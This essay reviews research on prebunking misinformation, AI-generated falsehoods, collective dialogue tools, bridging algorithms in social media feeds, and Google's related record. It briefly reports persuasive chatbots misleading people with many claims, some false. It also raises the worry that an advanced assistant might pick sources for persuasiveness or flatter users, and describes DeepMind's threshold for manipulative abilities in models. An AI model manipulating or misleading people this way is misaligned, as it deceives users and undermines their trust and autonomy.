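A prebunk can wear off, like a vaccine. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research in which people who had watched a video were still better at spotting manipulation 30 days later. The effect faded fastest in the first few days, and those who remembered the lesson best kept the most protection. A 30-second version worked as well as one of nearly two minutes. An advertiser can run the video again, so the problem is mainly the cost of repeating it.

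Changing people's behaviour is harder than teaching them to recognise manipulation, because a survey question prompts them to look for a trick and nobody prompts them while they are scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculation helps people recognise techniques in a direct test. They examined whether it also helps people notice emotional manipulation unprompted and disengage from it. As their title indicates, the benefit was limited.

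An earlier British experiment was more encouraging. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, put real misinformation posts into a simulated feed and recorded how 2,430 people engaged with them. Inoculation reduced engagement more than tags marking posts as false did. So people who learn to recognise misinformation can also engage with it less, at least in a simulation, but a campaign can't assume that they will.

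Getting people to watch is also difficult. *Inoculation hesitancy* reports that people think they are better than average at detecting misinformation, see little need for help, and are reluctant to accept it from sources they don't trust. Advertising partly avoids this problem because nobody has to sign up, but about 82% of the people who saw the 2022 ads didn't watch for 30 seconds. Moonshot responded by making 20-second ads that viewers can't skip, but these versions did worse in the European test.

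### When there is no trick to spot

Jon Roozenbeek, the lead author of the 2022 study, raised what may be the most serious objection on the day Google announced its German campaign. He doubted that prebunking or media literacy would help much once automatically generated misinformation became hard to identify (Meyer, 2023, *Google is using 'prebunking' to fight misinformation*). Prebunking has to teach people a particular skill, he said, and there is none to teach when content has "no markers you can pick up on."

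How far this applies depends on the kind of misuse. AI pictures that stir up anger about immigration use the same emotional appeals as older propaganda, so a lesson on emotional manipulation should apply to them. The EU campaign's lesson on missing context explicitly covered AI-generated material. Invented online personas, the third most common tactic in the misuse study, resemble the fake grassroots movements in one of the Ukrainian videos. Viewers of that video improved by 17.8%, the best result in any of these campaigns.

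Impersonation, the most common tactic, is harder to prebunk because it can work without scapegoating or false choices, as when a scammer uses a cloned voice to ask for a bank transfer. The persuasive chatbots in recent experiments are harder still, since they persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, some of them false. A video could warn people to be careful when a chatbot gives a long list of facts, but a good answer to a difficult question may look the same. People have to check the claims to tell the two apart, and a lesson in rhetoric doesn't help much with that.

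An alternative is to warn people about the source. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,223 people (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025). Some participants received an inoculation designed to lower their trust in information from AI before they read a misleading AI-generated article. It lowered their general trust but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer that AI may mislead also had no effect. Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, but only inoculation and debunking together removed it entirely.

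The warning on its own had a poor result, because it made people more suspicious of AI in general and they were still misled by the article in front of them. This doesn't refute Goldberg's approach, since the warning was about a source and her videos teach people to recognize manipulation techniques. But it counts against the hope that prebunking could largely replace the slower work of correction.

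A larger review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, is more favourable. It pooled 60 effects from 24 randomised trials with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Corrective information worked most consistently when people received it before the misinformation, while labels on AI content had much more variable effects. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) puts the reduction in the credibility of misinformation at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

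These results may conflict less than they appear to. The panel's "preventive" measures cover more than inoculation, since they include short explanations of how AI produces text, reminders that it makes mistakes and prompts to think about accuracy. The review also measured how credible people found misinformation, whereas Spearing and colleagues measured whether it affected their reasoning, which it can do even when people doubt it.

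The review is also limited, particularly for AI, because most of the trials took place in the United States and Western Europe and used fixed passages of text. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, think its estimates of AI's influence are probably too low, because chatbots seem to persuade people more than fixed text does.

### People who judge information together

Goldberg's own research suggests a different problem with lessons aimed at individuals. *Practicing Information Sensibility* (Hassoun, Beacock et al., 2023), on which she is third author, describes how 35 young Americans assessed what they saw online. They mostly came across information without searching for it, and social motives shaped those encounters more than a wish to find the truth. They interpreted the information together, as members or would-be members of groups.

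The participants sought what the researchers call "information sensibility", a socially informed awareness of the value of a piece of information. The researchers conclude that remedies for misinformation should also be part of people's social lives online. With 35 participants, the study can't show how common these habits are, but they fit badly with a video that relies on each viewer to remember a definition and apply it alone.

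Some of the campaigns have moved in this direction. The Ukrainian videos used local influencers, humour and family conversations in the kitchen, and Moonshot credits the influencers with part of their success. The influencers may have helped, but the Indonesian campaign, aimed at young adults, also used local influencers and gained only 1.8%. The two campaigns differed in many other ways, including the war in Ukraine, so comparing them reveals little about the influencers' effect. A fairer test would give the same lesson to two similar groups, one from a stranger in an advertisement and the other from somebody they follow.

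### Letting AI do the prebunking

Generative AI could first help with production. Moonshot says videos with local actors or influencers have had more impact than animation in some places, but cost more and take longer to make. AI tools could adapt a script to a local accent, setting and sense of humour in an afternoon, and Slovak viewers might not have had to watch a dubbed version. But the tools couldn't reproduce the trust people have in an influencer they already know.

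AI could also teach people to recognise misinformation. *The seven roles of generative AI* (Nygren, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) includes "teacher", "persuader" and "playmaker" among the roles AI could play against misinformation. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot could ask what a user has been seeing online, invent a harmless example of the same trick and let the user practise spotting it. The paper, which Roozenbeek co-wrote, also warns that AI can make things up, reinforce biases and manipulate people, and calls for human oversight.

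The closest evidence comes from debunking. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories in a 2024 experiment. The participants most invested in a theory often resisted its arguments. Some thought the chatbot was naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A prebunking chatbot might meet less resistance if it reached people before they committed to a belief.

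A chatbot would still be harder to test than a video. Researchers know every word a video's viewers will hear, but a chatbot writes new replies for each person, and Wardle and colleagues point out that a short prompt gives researchers little control over them. If a reply contained a false claim, the chatbot would misinform people who had come to learn how to resist misinformation. Somebody would have to keep checking its conversations in every language it used, which would bring back some of the labour that makes fact-checking slow.

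## What platforms and AI developers should do

Prebunking relies on people to protect themselves, but Goldberg and her co-authors' other recommendations put more responsibility on companies and governments. They want AI developers to make assistants more accurate and to restrict some political uses. They also want platforms to promote posts that people on opposing sides both value. Researchers have since tested this idea on real social media feeds, where it slightly reduced hostility between political parties.

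### Changes to AI assistants

The misinformation chapter proposes seven remedies. Its authors link only some of them to a particular risk, but the likely matches are fairly clear:

| Remedy | Main risk it addresses | Weakness the authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what assistants can do, for instance by stopping them from giving political opinions | One-sided answers, hypertargeted disinformation | Models can develop abilities nobody planned |
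| Detect or watermark AI-made content | Erosion of shared knowledge | Detectors do badly on short texts and in languages other than English |
| Personalise less and prompt users to think critically | One-sided answers | Prompts could undermine users' autonomy unless developers are open about them |
| Make assistants cite sources and admit gaps in the data | Misplaced trust | An advanced model might choose sources because they persuade |
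| Restrict political and malicious uses through licences and terms of service | Hypertargeted disinformation | Bans on political advertising may favour incumbents, and violations are hard to trace |
| Label AI content, disclose bots and report harms | Erosion of shared knowledge | Critics say California's bot disclosure law lacks enforcement |
| Teach the public how assistants work | Misplaced trust | Prebunking against assistants' errors needs more testing |

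The later persuasion experiments most strongly support the advice on accuracy, since users were bad at noticing which of a chatbot's many claims were false. Citations would let users check those claims, but few people will open 37 links during a 15-minute conversation, so developers would also have to check accuracy themselves. The case for less personalisation is weaker, since tailoring messages to users made them only slightly more persuasive. Less personalisation might still stop an assistant from telling people what they want to hear.

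An early OpenAI classifier for detecting AI-written text caught 26% of AI-written English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 essays, the classifier would correctly flag 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the other 900, so about three in four accusations would be false. Detectors have changed since then, but even a good one will make many false accusations when most of the texts it checks are human-written.

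In the misuse study, Goldberg and her co-authors add that developers can block requests that break their rules. This helps against sexual images of real people, for example, but less against impersonation, because developers are deliberately making pictures and voices more realistic. The researchers say restricting a capability may be justified when the risk of misuse is high and other measures are insufficient. They also want companies to share anonymised data on misuse, as the aviation industry does with safety data, because press reports miss many cases.

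### Four proposals for public conversation

In a paper on digital public squares, Goldberg and colleagues propose wider use of collective dialogue, bridging systems, community moderation and proof of humanity. The paper resulted from a meeting in New York on 3 April 2024, where more than 70 people from universities, campaign groups, technology companies and government discussed AI and public debate.

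Collective dialogue falls between a survey and a focus group. On Polis, an open-source platform, people write short statements and vote on each other's, but can't reply to them directly. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. Analysing the results thoroughly can take dozens of hours, and language models could do some of that work. They could also translate statements, suggest follow-up questions and predict how people would have voted on statements they never saw.

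Goldberg and colleagues warn that predicted votes could misrepresent the public and leave people feeling disenfranchised. They also warn that models produce false information and represent minority views poorly. They suggest letting the public read every statement, including those that moderators removed, and creating an appeals body independent of the organisers. In the short term, they mainly recommend building open-source tools that ordinary organisations can use.

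Bridging systems apply a similar idea to social media. Most feeds favour posts that users are likely to click on or share. A bridging system ranks posts higher when people who usually disagree both approve of them. Suppose that 60 users belong to group A and 40 to group B, and that they vote on two posts:

| Post | Approval in A | Approval in B | Total approvals | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
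| An attack on B's leader | 57 of 60 (95%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 61 | 10% |
| A plan for a safer road crossing | 33 of 60 (55%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 57 | 55% |

The attack ranks first by total approvals, 61 to 57, but the road crossing ranks first by the lower of the two approval rates, 55% to 10%.

Real platforms often don't know which group a user belongs to. X's Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, works out the main division from their past ratings. A simplified version of the formula is:

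predicted rating = note's general helpfulness + (user's position × note's position)

If a note's position is +1, the second term raises the predicted rating for a user at +1 and lowers it for a user at −1. When both users rate the note highly, partisanship can't explain both ratings, so the algorithm gives the note a higher score for general helpfulness. X displays notes with high scores.

Language models can also assess a post's wording without any data about its readers. Jigsaw has built classifiers for curiosity, compassion, reasoning and personal stories. This approach is better for privacy, but people could game it with sarcastic expressions of curiosity.

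Goldberg and colleagues also accept that bridging may promote bland posts and hinder dissent. In the example above, the attack on B's leader might be an accurate report of bribery, but if it got the same votes, the system would still rank it low. They recommend being open about how the ranking works and using several signals, which would help users notice this problem but wouldn't remove it.

The paper's advice on community moderation concerns the volunteers who run groups on Reddit, Discord and Facebook. AI could summarise members' concerns, sort complaints by urgency and warn people before they post something that breaks a group's rules. It could also disadvantage people whose style of writing is rare in its training data, or miss what a particular group considers acceptable. In research cited in the paper, ChatGPT 3.5 did worse than chance at moderating Reddit forums that required expertise.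 Newer models are far more capable, though they may still lack information about a group's unwritten rules.

Goldberg and colleagues want platforms to pay moderators or support them in other ways, and to leave crises such as suicide threats to humans. Some platforms had been reducing their support for moderators. Discord ended its moderator academy in 2022. In 2023, Reddit cut off free access to the data feed that many moderators' tools relied on, and replaced some moderators who closed their forums in protest.

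Proof of humanity means showing that an online account belongs to a real person. AI makes this more urgent because it can now solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and it lets one person run many convincing fake accounts. One possible answer is a "personhood credential", a digital credential that a government or another trusted body issues after checking that someone is a real person. The credential stays on that person's phone. They can then prove to a website that it is valid without revealing who they are, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof.

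This partly answers the objection that verification threatens anonymity. The website doesn't learn the user's name, but the issuer may know it, and a dissident may have reason not to trust a government issuer. Goldberg and colleagues warn about data leaks, coerced biometric checks and giving a single issuer too much power. They recommend that services request only the proof they need and be prevented from linking a person's visits. They also suggest that dialogue platforms add existing systems such as Worldcoin, which scans people's irises, though they note elsewhere that not everyone has an iris. Verified humans can still be dishonest, so platforms would still have to look for suspicious behaviour.

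Their advice to governments is more general. They call for rules on bias and transparency, notice to users when AI is involved, and legal remedies for people harmed by errors in verification. They ask researchers to run controlled trials under real conditions, and companies to disclose enough for outsiders to judge the results.

### Collective dialogue in practice

Jigsaw has used collective dialogue most prominently in Bowling Green, Kentucky. PBS reported that Jigsaw approached Doug Gorman, the elected head of Warren County, who was already consulting community leaders about the area's rapid growth. The public vote ran on Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025, according to Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini model, then grouped the ideas and measured agreement.

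Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas, nearly 8,000 participants and over a million votes, and calls the project the largest town hall in US history. Participants voted on an average of about 125 ideas each, or roughly 3% of the total. They made up about one in twenty of the county's residents and had chosen to take part, so even a perfect summary of their views might not have represented the county.

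Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports an average saving of 28 days of work and says 83% of the residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. Both figures come from Google's own promotional material, and the second measures residents' expectations. As MIT Technology Review (2025) put it, the real test was whether the government would act on the results.

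On 30 April 2026 the county's governing body received the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which sets out nine priorities, including universal childcare and early education, riverfront development and new approaches to housing. Eight volunteer groups had reviewed the residents' ideas and combined them with their own, so it is hard to tell how much difference the public vote made. The plan consists of recommendations, which the county may or may not carry out.

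Goldberg's personal role in Bowling Green is unclear. Jigsaw's account credits Jigsaw and its local partner, InnoEngine, without naming individuals, though she later taught a workshop with the area's planning director. She has written more directly about a national project that Jigsaw ran with the Napolitan Institute in September 2025. *Visualizing "We the People"* (Schirch and Goldberg, 2026) describes how more than 2,400 Americans from all 435 congressional districts discussed what freedom and equality meant to them.

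Participants wrote at length, and an AI asked them follow-up questions based on their answers. They then explored a summary of everyone's views and rated statements the AI had written to express broad agreement. Most of the 26 statements got over 80% support. Afterwards, 94% of participants felt the process had represented their views accurately, and three in four said they understood opposing views better.

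These results are encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into them. The AI wrote the statements to capture consensus, and most Americans approve of freedom and equality in general terms. A question about abortion or immigration would be a harder test. Schirch and Goldberg call the project a "promising pilot" and want it tried on more politically charged subjects. They also write that it narrows the "perception gap", people's tendency to exaggerate how extreme their opponents are, but the ratings they report don't measure that gap.

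The 94% figure doesn't settle the worry about minorities either, because a summary can satisfy nearly everyone while leaving out a small group. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions, and found that the models systematically under-represented minority positions. A smaller model, trained on 3,600 human judgments, scored the summaries. In a test on another 900 judgments, its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of about 0.48), so the size of the problem is uncertain. But the finding matches Goldberg and colleagues' warning and strengthens their case for publishing the original statements. Organisers could also ask people with unusual views whether they recognise themselves in the summary.

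### Bridging in real feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) put bridging to a more demanding test. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. The six-month experiment compared five new ranking methods with the platforms' own. Goldberg co-wrote the paper and helped build the classifiers behind two of the methods. Jigsaw paid for part of the work.

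Taken together, the new methods reduced partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. They found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

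The results for individual methods give weaker support for bridging. Promoting constructive posts had no significant effect on its own. Promoting them while also demoting insults and outrage did have a significant effect, although the difference between these two versions could have been due to chance. Adding news from reliable and politically varied outlets worked about as well as the combined version. The method closest to the road-crossing example, which promoted posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, had no significant effect on hostility.

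An obvious objection to bridging is that platforms make money from engagement. Goldberg and colleagues argued in 2024 that better conversation can be good for business, citing a Facebook experiment in which related changes raised comment views by 0.69%. In newer evidence, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, but time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. The daily changes are small, but the drop on Facebook adds up to more than two hours per user over a year. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the methods that added news or challenged political stereotypes.

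Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and other prominent users would have a reason to post differently. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. The experiment also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

### Google's own record

Some of Google's conduct fits this advice. YouTube began letting users add notes to videos in 2024, and it uses a bridging algorithm to choose which notes are helpful. Goldberg and colleagues recommend transparency in such systems, but when they described the feature that year, YouTube had not published the algorithm. Jigsaw has released the code for its national conversation, so other organisations can run their own.

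It is also closing Perspective, the service that hosts the classifiers Goldberg helped build for the ranking experiment. According to the closure notice, AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. Other models can probably do the same job now, though small publishers will have to test them first.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for in its models. A model reaches the framework's threshold for manipulation if its manipulative abilities could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. DeepMind's later experiments with Gemini gave it a way to measure such abilities.

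The threshold fits the misinformation chapter's call for continuous monitoring, but it covers only extreme cases. An assistant that gave millions of people slightly one-sided answers might never reach it. Google also wrote the threshold and decides whether its own models have crossed it.

The suspicion that company researchers prefer remedies that don't affect the business isn't entirely fair to Goldberg and her co-authors, since changing how feeds rank posts would affect the core of a platform's business. They also want outsiders to evaluate the results. But they accept that companies have a "legitimate need to guard valuable intellectual property", and they leave open whether the law should require changes to ranking, so a company could endorse nearly everything in the paper and keep its current ranking.

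Independent testing is a better safeguard than trusting a company's motives. Goldberg and colleagues asked for experiments that don't need a platform's permission, and Stray and colleagues showed that a browser extension makes them possible. Their experiment didn't include YouTube, so the effect of bridging on Google's own video recommendations is still unknown.
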